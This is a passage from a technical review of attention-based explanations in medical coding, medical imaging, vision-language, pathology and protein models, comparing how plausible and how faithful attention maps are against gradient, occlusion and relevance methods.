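The design of the model probably explains much of why attention did well. Each code has one list of weights in the last layer, and all information reaches the prediction through that weighted sum. Edin and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for models whose final layer has several heads or a connection that bypasses the attention. The task also helps, because many codes depend on a single telling term, such as "hypertension". The same was true of the diabetes task where Jain and Wallace had found that moving the attention did change the answer.

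Rollout did far worse than last-layer attention on every measure. It highlighted so much text that fewer than 2% of the tokens it picked belonged to the coders' evidence.

Attention also has the advantage of being available at once. LIME and KernelSHAP, which run the model many times on altered inputs, took about 45 minutes per summary on a powerful graphics processor, too long for a coder checking a day's work. Because they were so slow, Edin and colleagues tried them on only one of the ten trained models, where LIME's F1 was 36.1, close to attention's 38.3.

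### Weight on punctuation

Attention's F1 scores varied much more between training runs than those of the gradient methods. The standard deviation was 5.3 points for attention and 1.2 for input × gradient, although the ten models coded almost equally well. A hospital that retrained its model could therefore get noticeably worse heatmaps with no change in accuracy.

Edin and colleagues traced much of the variation to tokens without letters or digits, such as asterisks, brackets and line breaks. These make up 32% of the tokens in the test summaries but only 6% of the tokens in the coders' evidence. Runs in which they took up a large share of the five most-attended tokens had less plausible and less faithful maps.

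They hypothesise that the transformer stores information about the surrounding text at these positions, where the last layer reads it. Nothing in training penalises this, so the positions can change from run to run. This would explain the poor faithfulness scores, much like the earlier case of evidence copied to the blank edge of a scan. If a tester masks a full stop that held the meaning of "hypertension", the word is still in the note and the transformer can store its meaning somewhere else. *Beyond Label Attention* (2024) offers some support. It presents a method that breaks a coding model's vectors into features people can read, and reports that these features reveal hidden meanings for more than 90% of the highlighted tokens that are medically irrelevant.

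If so, one could ignore punctuation. When Edin and colleagues set the scores of these tokens to zero, attention's F1 rose from 36.5 to 40.2, which closed more than half of the gap to AttInGrad. But this makes the map look better without making it a better explanation of the model. If the last layer did use a full stop to predict the diagnosis, deleting the full stop from the map hides evidence of a problem.

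### Training attention to match the coders

As another remedy, Cheng and colleagues had proposed training the attention weights to follow the marked evidence. Edin and colleagues trained ten models this way and found that attention's F1 rose from 36.6 to 42.2, while the F1 of input × gradient barely changed (31.6 to 32.0). If the training had taught the models to rely on better evidence, scores for every attribution method should have risen. Edin and colleagues therefore suspect that the training mostly improved the attention map and left the models' reasoning unchanged.

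The faithfulness scores fit this suspicion. Comprehensiveness was about the same (0.84, up from 0.82), while sufficiency got worse, from 0.29 to 0.42. The evidence is weak, since sufficiency varied a lot between runs and Edin and colleagues warn that a closely related score is unsuitable for comparing different models. The gain in plausibility is much clearer than any gain in faithfulness. Marking evidence is also expensive, because every new version of a coding system needs its own marked evidence. AttInGrad reached about the same F1 without training on any, though it still needed some to set the score above which a token is highlighted.

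### When the coder and the model rely on different words

In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) used AttInGrad to look more closely at what these models highlight, testing only plausibility. In about 80% of cases, their best model highlighted at least one token the coders had marked. They also read the cases with no overlap and judged that in roughly half, the highlighted words meant the same as the marked ones.

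Some of the mismatches involve drugs. For shingles, a model highlighted the drug acyclovir as well as the disease, and for hypertension it highlighted "ACE", from the name of a class of blood pressure drugs. Beckh and colleagues note that a drug does not prove a diagnosis, since doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition. A coder would be right to reject it as evidence. But if the shingles prediction depended partly on acyclovir, a faithful map has to highlight the drug, which will lower the map's plausibility score. Hiding the drug's name and measuring how far the predicted probability of shingles falls would show whether the prediction depended on it.

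Plausibility and faithfulness also conflict when the model makes mistakes. Edin and colleagues found that explanations matched the coders' marks much less well for codes the model had missed. This makes the maps less plausible, but a faithful map should not highlight evidence the model overlooked.

Neither study could score explanations for the opposite mistake, where the model assigns a code that the coders reject, because no correct evidence exists for comparison. Beckh and colleagues want researchers at least to report how many such codes there are. Explanations matter most in these cases, since a convincing highlight could persuade a coder to bill for a disease the patient doesn't have. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't require evidence marked by humans, so researchers could already apply them to wrong codes.

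### Evidence written by a language model

Some recent work uses a large language model instead of attention to find the text that supports a code. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) tests the faithfulness of attention in CAML and two later coding models. It also evaluates the plausibility of passages that language models picked out when given a note and a code. It describes these passages as strongly plausible and uses those from Google's Gemini 2 Flash to train a coding model. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) also uses a language model to search discharge summaries for supporting text. The model found supporting text for 78% of the codes, and human evaluators accepted 4,497 of 4,645 passages (97%) as plausible.

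The passages Gemini selects are probably more useful to a coder than an attention map that matches a third of the marked words. But they are evidence about the patient and can't show why CAML assigned a code. The search found no evidence for 21% of the codes. A model trained to predict those codes may be learning from hints that no coder would accept, or from nothing in the summary.

### Attention as the source of an answer

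Claims that attention makes models easier to interpret have meanwhile moved to newer kinds of model. Elhanashi and Saponara's (2026) review of health monitoring in *Intelligent Real-Time Healthcare and Biomedical Monitoring Systems* repeats one such remark about a heart-rhythm classifier. The classifier runs a recurrent network over the signal before applying attention, an arrangement that Choi and colleagues designed RETAIN to avoid.

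*Loyola at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) describes an entry in a shared task in which language models draft replies to patients' messages and support them with evidence from the patient's clinical notes. The entry tries three methods that need no further training: prompting alone, clustering related text, and using the model's attention to decide which parts of the notes support the reply. Combining clustering and attention worked best, and the abstract reports a substantial improvement in factuality over the baseline.

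Attribution by attention generally uses the weights that a language model places on the words of the notes as it writes each token of its reply. The system adds up these weights for each sentence in the notes and cites the sentence with the highest total. Like any heatmap, the method involves choices, such as whether to sum or average the weights. Sums favour long sentences, while averages favour short ones that contain a single high-weight token, which may be a full stop.

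Suppose a patient asks why the hospital stopped their blood thinner. The system replies that they had internal bleeding and cites the sentence "warfarin held due to GI bleed". The citation is correct, and better factuality means more replies and citations like these. But a correct citation does not show that the model *used* the sentence. Bleeding is the most common reason to stop a blood thinner, so the model might have given the same reply from general medical knowledge.

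One could test whether the reply depended on the cited sentence by deleting it and recalculating the probability the model gives its original reply. A fall from 0.60 to 0.05 would show that it did, while a fall to only 0.55 would mean that the citation is correct but was not the reason for the reply. The test should also delete other sentences of similar length as a control, and remove all the sentences about the bleeding together in case one can replace another. A higher factuality score can't substitute for this test. Separating the effect of attention from that of clustering would also require comparing the combination with clustering alone, not just with the baseline.

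A doctor reviewing the draft can check the citation by reading one sentence, however the system found it. But how the system reached its answer would matter for the next patient, whose blood thinner the hospital stopped because of planned surgery. A model that based its answer on the notes would give surgery as the reason, while one that relied on general knowledge might again answer "bleeding" and cite whichever sentence had the most attention.

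## Medical and natural images: do the maps show the evidence the model used?

On photographs and medical scans, attention maps often highlight the object or lesion that a person would point to. Fewer studies have tested whether the model's answer depended on that region. In those tests, the maps' performance ranged from very good, for a chest X-ray classifier whose maps combined attention with gradients, to roughly chance level, for several vision-language models and many pathology models.

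### Why vision transformers revived the practice

Until about 2020, most image networks were convolutional and had no attention weights to draw, so researchers explained them with Grad-CAM or occlusion. Vision transformers do have attention weights, and the class token's attention to each patch can be drawn directly as a map. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) made this map famous. Its method, DINO, trains a vision transformer without labels by teaching it to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. In the last layer, the class token's attention traced the outline of the main object, although the training data did not mark where objects were.

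Such an outline shows that the network separates objects from their background. It doesn't explain a diagnosis or any other label, because DINO's training uses no labels. If someone later trains a classifier on top of the network to tell dog breeds apart, the classifier may rely only on the ears even though the map covers the whole dog.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) described a flaw in these maps. Several large vision transformers, including DINO's successor DINOv2, gave very high attention to a few patches of empty background, such as sky, which showed up as bright specks. The vectors at these patches were unusually long and held little information about their own patch but more than usual about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches as storage. The specks largely disappeared when they added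 registers, a few extra positions that correspond to no part of the image.

Edin and colleagues suspect that punctuation in discharge summaries plays a similar role. Registers make the map cleaner, but the map does not show attention that goes to the registers, so it can leave out part of the information the class token uses.

### How well the maps match experts' boxes

DINO's maps outlined everyday objects, but it was unclear whether they would work as well on medical images. Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, tested this on four datasets: colon polyps, breast tumours on MRI, inflammation of the oesophagus, and abnormalities on bone X-rays. They trained the same vision transformer from four starting points. One was a set of random weights, and the other three were weights already trained on a large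 set of ordinary photographs, using labels, DINO, or MAE, a method that reconstructs hidden patches.

Chung and colleagues compared three kinds of map: the class token's attention in the last layer, Grad-CAM, and the class-specific method from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, which they call the Chefer method. For each dataset, medical experts drew boxes around the disease in 50 images. The table shows how often the brightest point of the attention map fell inside the expert's box, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

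| Starting point | Colon polyps | Breast tumours | Oesophagus | Bones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 96% (96.0%) | 18% (74.6%) | 98% (69.3%) | 40% (70.2%) |
| Photographs with labels | 36% (99.7%) | 30% (78.9%) | 88% (85.3%) | 94% (80.6%) |
| DINO | 68% (99.6%) | 52% (78.5%) | 96% (85.0%) | 90% (81.0%) |
| MAE | 96% (99.6%) | 36% (79.8%) | 82% (85.5%) | 76% (82.2%) |

The maps did worst on breast tumours, where even the best model's map had its brightest point outside the box around the tumour about half the time. DINO's advantage on photographs carried over only partly to medical images. It produced the best maps for breast tumours, but MAE did better on polyps and ordinary training with labels did better on bones.

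The models' accuracy had little relation to the quality of their attention maps. On polyps, the model that had learned from labelled photographs was the most accurate, but its maps were by far the worst. On the oesophagus, the least accurate model had the best maps. It was right only 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, yet the brightest point of its map almost always fell inside the experts' box. The size of the boxes probably explains this. Chung and colleagues note that the boxes for the oesophagus and bone images often cover a large area, so the brightest point can fall inside one even if the map is imprecise.

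Chung and colleagues also drew the tightest box around the brightest 5% of each map and measured how much it overlapped with the expert's box. On this stricter measure, the Chefer method beat raw attention in 13 of 16 comparisons. Raw attention did better when the test was whether the map's brightest point fell inside the expert's box, winning ten of 16 comparisons and tying two. Both methods usually beat Grad-CAM. For breast tumours, the overlap was below 0.1 (where 1 is perfect) for every method. Chung and colleagues recommend attention for finding the single most important location and the Chefer method for other purposes.

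The review *Interpretable Medical Imagery Diagnosis with Self-Attentive Transformers* (Lai, 2024) gives a comparable ranking. Raw last-layer attention scores 46% for overlap with the correct outline, rollout 55%, the Chefer method 58% and a more recent method 66%. An applied paper that shows raw attention because it needs no extra computation is therefore using one of the weaker maps, even for finding the right region.

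None of these scores measures faithfulness, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with expert annotations can therefore pick the wrong method as best.

### How a blank map can score 97%

The most favorable figures for attention maps come from Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026), who concluded in *Is our attention misplaced?* that attention is not misplaced. They trained a vision transformer and a convolutional network to separate healthy from diseased chest X-rays, and did the same for mammograms. They used attention rollout to make maps for the transformer and occlusion for the convolutional network. The transformer's maps agreed with radiologists' annotations 94.72% of the time on X-rays and 96.96% on mammograms, compared with 88.07% and 94.85% for the convolutional network's.

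The agreement score is a pixel-by-pixel comparison called XNOR. Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle turned each map into black and white with a cut-off at 0.5 and did the same with the radiologist's annotation. A pixel counts as agreement if both mark it or if *neither* does. For an image of $N$ pixels,

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{\text{lesion pixels missed} + \text{healthy pixels highlighted}}{N}$$

Most of a medical image is healthy, so most of the agreement between the heatmap and the lesion annotation comes from background that neither marks. Suppose the lesion covers 300 of an image's 10,000 pixels, or 3%. The table compares XNOR, which counts this shared background as agreement, with intersection over union, which ignores it by dividing the number of pixels that both mark by the number that at least one marks.

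| Map | Lesion pixels found | Healthy pixels highlighted | XNOR agreement | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| Covers two thirds of the lesion | 200 | 200 | 97% | 0.40 |
| Covers the whole lesion with a wide margin | 300 | 400 | 96% | 0.43 |
| Right size, wrong place | 0 | 300 | 94% | 0 |

The blank map scores the same as a fairly good one and higher than the only map that marks the whole lesion. A score of 95% or 97% could come from any of these maps.

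Healthy images raise the score further because they have no annotation, so a blank map matches the radiologist on every pixel. About two thirds of the test X-rays were healthy, as calculated from the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in the paper. Even if the radiologists' boxes covered 15% of every diseased X-ray, a blank map would average 95% across the test set, slightly more than the transformer's 94.72%. Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle do not report the score of a blank map, and without that comparison their figures are not evidence that the attention maps locate disease.

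The transformer's lead over the convolutional network is equally hard to interpret. It could mean that rollout highlighted fewer pixels than occlusion did. The transformer also learned from X-rays or mammograms throughout, while most of the convolutional network kept the weights it had learned from everyday photographs. An occlusion map that disagrees with the radiologist may still accurately show the evidence the network used.

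Even a better overlap score would not show whether a diagnosis is correct, because a map can highlight a real abnormality when the model gets the diagnosis wrong. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) used integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, to examine wrong diagnoses by three chest X-ray classifiers. For one type of wrong diagnosis, the maps concentrated on real abnormalities more than chance would predict. In one of the classifiers, a transformer, about half of the missed findings were "attentive" misses, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap with a radiologist's box is not evidence that the diagnosis is correct. They didn't test attention maps, but a hospital that approved a model because its attention fell on abnormal tissue would run the same risk.

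### A good result on collapsed lungs

*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence in favour of attention-based maps on X-rays. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Wollek and colleagues trained a vision transformer to detect pneumothorax and tested it on three public datasets.

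Their method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient for the chosen diagnosis, sets negative results to zero, and then combines the layers as in rollout. The resulting map is therefore specific to pneumothorax, unlike an ordinary rollout map.

A deletion test replaced image patches in two orders, starting with either the patches the map marked as most important or those it marked as least important. The replacements came from an X-ray to which the model gave no chance of pneumothorax, which avoided using black squares. On the largest set of pneumothorax images, the area under the confidence curve was 0.04 when the most important patches were replaced first and 0.67 when they were replaced last. For Grad-CAM, applied to the same transformer, the areas were 0.12 and 0.37.

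Outperforming Grad-CAM is weak evidence, since Chung and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM works poorly on vision transformers. The gap between 0.04 and 0.67 is stronger evidence. If the map were uninformative, the order in which patches were removed would make no difference on average, and the two areas would be about equal. The gap was also large on the other two datasets (0.03 against 0.55, and 0.02 against 0.73), so for this model the map identified patches that the prediction depended on.

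The same maps overlapped poorly with the disease. On the largest set, only about 16% of the highlighted area fell inside the outlined pneumothorax, averaged over different brightness cut-offs. Wollek and colleagues looked at individual images and found that this was partly because some maps highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air, instead of the pneumothorax. Patients with a tube have usually already been diagnosed, so the tube helps a model predict pneumothorax but doesn't help a doctor find untreated cases. Maps that reveal this reliance on the tube would score poorly on a test of overlap with experts' outlines.

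It is unclear how much of this success is due to attention, because Wollek and colleagues didn't test raw attention or ordinary rollout. Their result agrees with Poolpol and colleagues' study of breast MRI, where rollout with gradients also beat a random order in most versions of the deletion test. Both studies support gradient-weighted maps of classifiers, but that support doesn't extend to the raw class-token attention that some papers print.

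### Vision-language models and chest X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the most thorough audit of attention maps in medical vision-language models. They concentrated on MedGemma, Google's four-billion-parameter medical model, in its base form and two fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuning made the model less likely to change its answer when someone rephrased the question. They also examined LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model. All of them answered questions such as whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart.

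They tested the maps in three ways.

One test compared the brightest tenth of the attention map with the radiologist's box on 637 X-rays from the PadChest dataset. For base MedGemma, the radiologist's box had the lowest overlap score, 0.037, compared with 0.042 for the same box moved to one side, 0.048 for a box of random size and 0.052 for a distant box. The pattern was the same in the other layers examined.

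Sadanandan and Behzadan tested raw attention, rollout, attention multiplied by gradients, and a variant of Grad-CAM on 643 cases from another dataset, CheXlocalize, in which radiologists had outlined the abnormality pixel by pixel. None of the vision-language models' maps had more than 22% of their total brightness inside the outline. Rollout did no better than a shuffled map.

The table gives the rank correlation between the raw attention on each patch and how much hiding that patch (occlusion) weakened the model's preference for its answer. The other columns show how much of the occlusion map and of the attention map fell inside the radiologist's box.

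| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion | Occlusion map inside the box | Attention map inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, a few layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

The negative correlations are statistically reliable but small. At a correlation of −0.098, the patch with more attention is the more important one in roughly 47% of random pairs, so the map is almost useless for identifying which patches matter. LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation is not a reason to trust its maps, because the model hardly uses the image.

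For MedGemma, more of the occlusion map than of the attention map lies inside the box marking the diseased area, so the model relied on that area more than its attention map suggests. For Qwen3-VL, a fifth of the attention lies inside the box but only 3% of the occlusion map does, so a doctor looking at the attention map would be reassured by evidence the model mostly didn't use.

Two ordinary X-ray classifiers, with maps made by Grad-CAM, served as controls. Both did clearly better than shuffled maps on the outlines, which Sadanandan and Behzadan take as proof that the test can identify a good map. On exact outlines, however, some of the MedGemma maps did about as well as one of these controls. That classifier placed 21% of its map inside the outline, which is also below 22%. Its brightest point fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, 12.5 percentage points more often than a shuffled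 map's did. For one version of MedGemma, the brightest point of the map made by multiplying attention by gradients fell inside the outline in 39.7% of cases, 17.1 points more often than a shuffled map's did.

In a separate insertion test, one classifier's map scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. The vision-language models' maps differed from a random order by at most 0.024 in either direction. The classifier's advantage was statistically clear but tiny, so this test hardly separates good maps from bad ones.

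The occlusion result is the strongest evidence against attention, though this test had no positive control. When Sadanandan and Behzadan used only the size of each change, ignoring its direction, raw attention had correlations between −0.20 and −0.26 for the MedGemma models. Integrated gradients, which does not use attention weights, did about as badly (−0.21 to −0.28), and no method they tried on these models exceeded 0.06. The safest reading is that none of the available maps, including attention, predicts how occlusion affects these models.

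On a second dataset, 300 questions about X-rays from VinDr-CXR, the correlations for the three MedGemma models were slightly positive, between +0.05 and +0.06. Attention was still a poor guide to the radiologists' boxes, since the true box held more attention than a shuffled control in only 27% to 33% of cases. Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that the correlation's change of sign between datasets is itself a reason not to rely on the maps. That seems right, but the two datasets together suggest almost no relation, so it would be too strong to conclude that attention points away from the evidence.

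A model can use the right part of an image even if no heatmap shows it. The relevant attention weights in CheXagent, a model built for chest X-rays, aren't accessible, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the region a radiologist had boxed and compared the effect with hiding a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the boxed region weakened the answer far more, whether they used grey fill or blurring. On PadChest, there was no clear difference. This comparison needs a radiologist's box but only two extra runs of the model, and it tests whether the model used the boxed region, which is what people usually hope to learn from a heatmap.

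Sadanandan and Behzadan note that occlusion can partly miss a sign smaller than one patch, and that they had to use a coarser grid for Qwen3-VL because memory was limited. They haven't tried every attribution method or any model with a component trained to point at evidence, which might do better. They don't claim that all explanations of vision-language models fail, or that the classifiers are better for patients. Some of their disease categories are also very small, with eight cases of pneumothorax and one lung lesion among the outlined images.

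These models and Wollek's classifier give opposite results. The choice of map doesn't seem to explain the difference, since attention multiplied by gradients also failed on MedGemma (−0.19 to −0.26). Wollek's classifier had one task and relied only on the image, while a vision-language model can also use the question and what it has learned about which findings are common. The studies also used different tests. Running Wollek's two-way deletion test on MedGemma would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

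### Ranking tiles of tissue

In pathology, attention maps rank the tiles of a slide by weights from either the pooling attention that Ilse and colleagues introduced or a small transformer. Researchers still present these weights as explanations. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) says they help identify the tiles most relevant to the diagnosis, and shows a map beside a pathologist's outline of a lung tumour. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) more cautiously calls its maps "qualitative, pathology-reviewed evidence", but still treats it as an advantage of a new model that its attention is more continuous over the tumour and leaks less into the background.

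Attention is good at finding tumours. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) presents a method that searches for important regions by altering the slide and rerunning the model. On ten slides of breast cancer that had spread to a lymph node, the model's attention separated tumour tiles from the rest better than this search did, and the search did far better than removing one tile at a time. But the comparison measures how well each map locates cancer, and a model's attention could highlight tumour tiles even if the model didn't base its answer on those tiles.

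In *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a model whose attention maps highlighted tumour that its predictions did not depend on. They pasted a blue square, imitating a pathologist's pen mark, into every cancer-free slide in a set of lymph-node slides, then trained a model with pooling attention on the set. The model classified the test slides perfectly, and on slides with cancer its attention map highlighted the tumour, as a pathologist would have wanted. But when they removed all the tumour tiles, the predictions stayed the same, because the model had learned to call a slide cancerous if it had no blue square.

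No heatmap could have shown this reason directly, because the evidence was something missing from the slide. A causal test can at least reveal a problem. When Kaczmarzyk and colleagues searched one cancerous slide for tiles that drove the prediction, they found only small effects spread across the whole slide. The attention weights still had to fall on some tiles, and they fell on the tumour.

HIPPO, the method behind these tests, adds or removes tiles and reruns the model. Pooling models accept any number of tiles in any order, so the tester doesn't need to replace removed tiles with grey squares or artificial tissue. This avoids most of the problems with filling in removed regions of X-rays, although a slide reduced to a few tiles is still unlike anything in the training data.

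HIPPO also revealed problems that nobody had planted. One model had classified all 129 test slides correctly. After Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed every tile that touched a tumour, it still classified 27% of the slides that had contained tumours as cancerous, and 41% of those that had contained large tumours. Removing a wider margin around the tumour reduced these errors, so the model was evidently using changes in the surrounding tissue. Those changes may be real signs of cancer, but a model that relies on them could miss a small, early tumour. When the researchers placed a single small tumour region into each of 80 healthy slides, the model missed it in 33.

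### How often attention fails on slides

A planted blue square proves that attention can mislead, but gives little evidence of how often it does. In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) measured this on four real tasks. The table compares a random order, attention and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. LRP divides the output among the inputs, working back layer by layer, so a tile can count for or against the prediction.

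| Task | Pooling model: random | Attention | LRP | Transformer: random | Rollout | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cancer in lymph nodes | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Telling two lung cancers apart | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Detecting HPV infection in head and neck cancer | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Detecting a TP53 gene mutation in lung cancer | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

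Hense and colleagues conclude that attention was faithful only in the simple task of finding tumours. In their results, however, attention also clearly beat a random order for the gene mutation and, in the pooling model, for the lung cancers. It was close to useless for HPV. LRP did better in every case, often by a wide margin, so attention at best gives a rough version of an explanation that other methods can give more accurately.

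Part of the problem is that attention scores have no sign, as an artificial task showed. Each "slide" was a set of handwritten digits, and the answer was yes if it contained more *different* digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9. A good map should rank the supporting digits highest and the opposing ones lowest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, random scores got 0.42, attention 0.45 and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) 0.91 in the pooling model, although the model solved the task almost perfectly. A 7 matters as much as an 8 in this task, but attention can't show that the 7 counts against a yes.

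The same group then ran a much larger comparison in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026). It covers 60 settings, from ten datasets, two networks for encoding tiles and three ways of combining the encoded tiles. The tasks include predicting survival and continuous measurements as well as classification. For each slide, they removed tiles from most to least important and then in the reverse order. They used the area between the two resulting curves as the score, much like the gap in Wollek's results.

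Across the 60 settings, LRP, integrated gradients, and a method that runs the model on each tile alone did consistently well. Attention fell into a weaker group that also contained the random order, though it was more competitive in classification than in the other tasks. In survival prediction, an attention map is hard to interpret because a bright tile might indicate either long or short survival.

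Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues developed the version of LRP that they tested, which could have biased the comparison. But the one-tile method, which is older and which they didn't develop, had the best average rank (1.8 out of 7, against 2.1 for LRP). The scoring puts attention at a disadvantage. If a map can identify tiles that count *against* the prediction, removing those first pushes the prediction up and widens the gap between the curves. Attention weights have no sign, so they can't identify such tiles, even when they correctly rank tiles by how much they matter. Some of attention's low score therefore reflects the missing sign rather than attention to irrelevant tissue. The missing sign is still a serious defect for a pathologist who wants to know why a model predicted a poor outcome.

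Even the better methods assign one number per tile. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) points out that a heatmap doesn't explain how a model combines evidence from different regions. If a model predicts a good outcome only when it finds immune cells *and* no dead tissue, a map can highlight immune cells and dead tissue without showing that rule.

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also report a case where attention suggested the cause of an error and removing the tissue confirmed it. One of their models had missed the cancer on a slide, and its attention was strongest on fatty tissue. When they removed the fat, the model detected the cancer. When they added the same fat to the 48 other cancerous slides, five models each missed between one and five cancers they had previously found.

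## Protein models: when attention matches known structure

Some attention heads in protein models closely match the folded shape of proteins, although the models were trained without any structures. The match holds even for proteins unlike those in the training data. This match is much weaker evidence about why a model predicts that a protein is an enzyme or an allergen, and few studies have tested whether attention explains such predictions.

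### Protein language models and contact maps

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. A protein language model is a transformer trained on millions of these chains, written as text with one letter for each of the 20 common amino acids. Developers usually train it like BERT, by hiding some of the amino acids in a chain and having the model predict them from the rest.

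A contact map is a square table showing which residues end up close together in the folded protein. It has one row and one column per residue, with a 1 for each pair within about 8 angstroms (0.8 millionths of a millimetre) and a 0 for every other pair. Researchers leave out pairs that are close along the chain, since these are near each other however the protein folds. The weights of one attention head form a table of the same size, so it is easy to check whether the largest weights fall on contacts.

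### The heads that Vig and colleagues found

Vig and colleagues compared attention with known structure in five protein models, using 5,000 protein sequences for each property they studied. For each head, they took every pair of residues with an attention weight above 0.3 and calculated the share in contact. For binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, they counted how often the residue receiving the attention was part of one.

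| Model | Training sequences | Heads | Contacts, best head | Binding sites, best head | Binding sites, average head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 31 million | 144 | 44.7% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| ProtAlbert | 216 million | 768 | 55.7% | over 50% | 19.8% |
| ProtBert | 216 million | 480 | 58.5% | 50.7% | 16.0% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 2.1 billion | 480 | 63.2% | 45.6% | 15.1% |
| ProtXLNet | 216 million | 480 | 44.5% | 15.1% | 6.2% |
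| Background frequency | | | 1.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The large weights in ProtBert-BFD's best head fall on contacts about 49 times as often as randomly chosen pairs of amino acids would. Chance can't explain a difference that large, even though this head was the best of 480.

The opening pictures in the paper by Vig and colleagues show two heads chosen because they match known annotations. One traces contacts in a barrel-shaped protein, and the other highlights a drug-binding site in an HIV enzyme. They also plotted the score of every head with at least 100 weights above 0.3, so readers can see how unusual the best ones are.

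These scores measure how often a head's large weights correspond to contacts, but not how many contacts it finds. A head with only a hundred large weights across 5,000 proteins could score 60% and still miss nearly every contact.

One of TapeBert's heads may seem to find binding sites only because it attends to cysteine, an amino acid that makes up 1.3% of residues. The head places nearly half of its large weights on binding sites, and 64% on residues that the cell chemically modifies after making the protein, which are only 0.8% of positions. But it also places 83% on cysteine. A rule that marks every cysteine might find these sites about as well, and Vig and colleagues did not test one. They did find that amino acids that often replace each other in evolution tend to receive attention from the same heads (a correlation of 0.73 for TapeBert). This suggests that the heads reflect some chemistry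 and not just amino acid identity, but it doesn't show that this head attends more to cysteines in binding sites than to other cysteines.

### Why contacts are the best case for attention

Contacts have an advantage over binding sites, because there is a good reason for a model to connect two residues that touch. Suppose a positively charged residue at position 40 touches a negatively charged one at position 112. If a mutation makes the first one negative, they repel each other and the fold becomes less stable, unless the second changes as well. Over millions of years, the protein's surviving relatives will tend to have opposite charges at the two positions. Biologists call this coevolution. A model predicting a hidden residue at position 112 can therefore do better by attending to position 40.

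Biologists used this pattern well before protein language models existed. They line up the sequences of related proteins so that matching positions share a column, then look for pairs of columns that change together. The standard tool is the Potts model, which has a table $W^{ij}$ for every pair of positions, with an entry for each combination of two amino acids. It gives a sequence $x$ the probability

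$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} W^{ij}(x_i, x_j)\Big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. (Most versions also have a term for each single position.) The pairs with the largest entries in their tables are the predicted contacts.

Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention*, derived a link between this model and attention. They simplified attention so that the weights depend only on positions, not on which amino acids a particular protein has there. Each head $h$ then has one set of weights for a whole protein family, along with one table $V^h$ of amino-acid combinations, and the Potts table becomes

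$$W^{ij}(a,b) = \sum_h \bar\alpha^h_{ij}\, V^h(a,b)$$

Here $\bar\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the average of the weights from $i$ to $j$ and from $j$ to $i$. The weights set which positions interact, and $V^h$ sets which amino acids are compatible at those positions. Bhattacharya and colleagues call this factored attention.

With enough heads, factored attention can reproduce any Potts model. Each pair of positions can have its own head, in which those two positions put almost all their attention on each other and every other position attends to itself. The sum for each pair then has only one term that matters, and the $V^h$ in that term can be the Potts model's table for the pair.

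In practice far fewer heads are enough, because residue pairs in contact for similar chemical reasons can share a table. The softmax also suits the problem because it favours a few large weights per row, and most residues have few contacts. In about 15,000 known structures, 80% of residues have four or fewer. Across 748 protein families, Potts models needed 12 billion parameters in total, while factored attention with 256 heads needed 3.2 billion.

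Bhattacharya and colleagues scored each method by taking the $L$ highest-ranked pairs in a protein of $L$ residues and calculating the fraction that were real contacts. The median was 0.47 for Potts models, 0.46 for factored attention and 0.48 for ProtBert-BFD. For ProtBert-BFD, they averaged six of its 480 attention heads, which they had picked for their accuracy on 500 families from the same collection. ProtBert-BFD did better than the others in families with fewer than 256 known sequences, where a Potts model has little to learn from. With more than about a thousand sequences, the three did about equally well.

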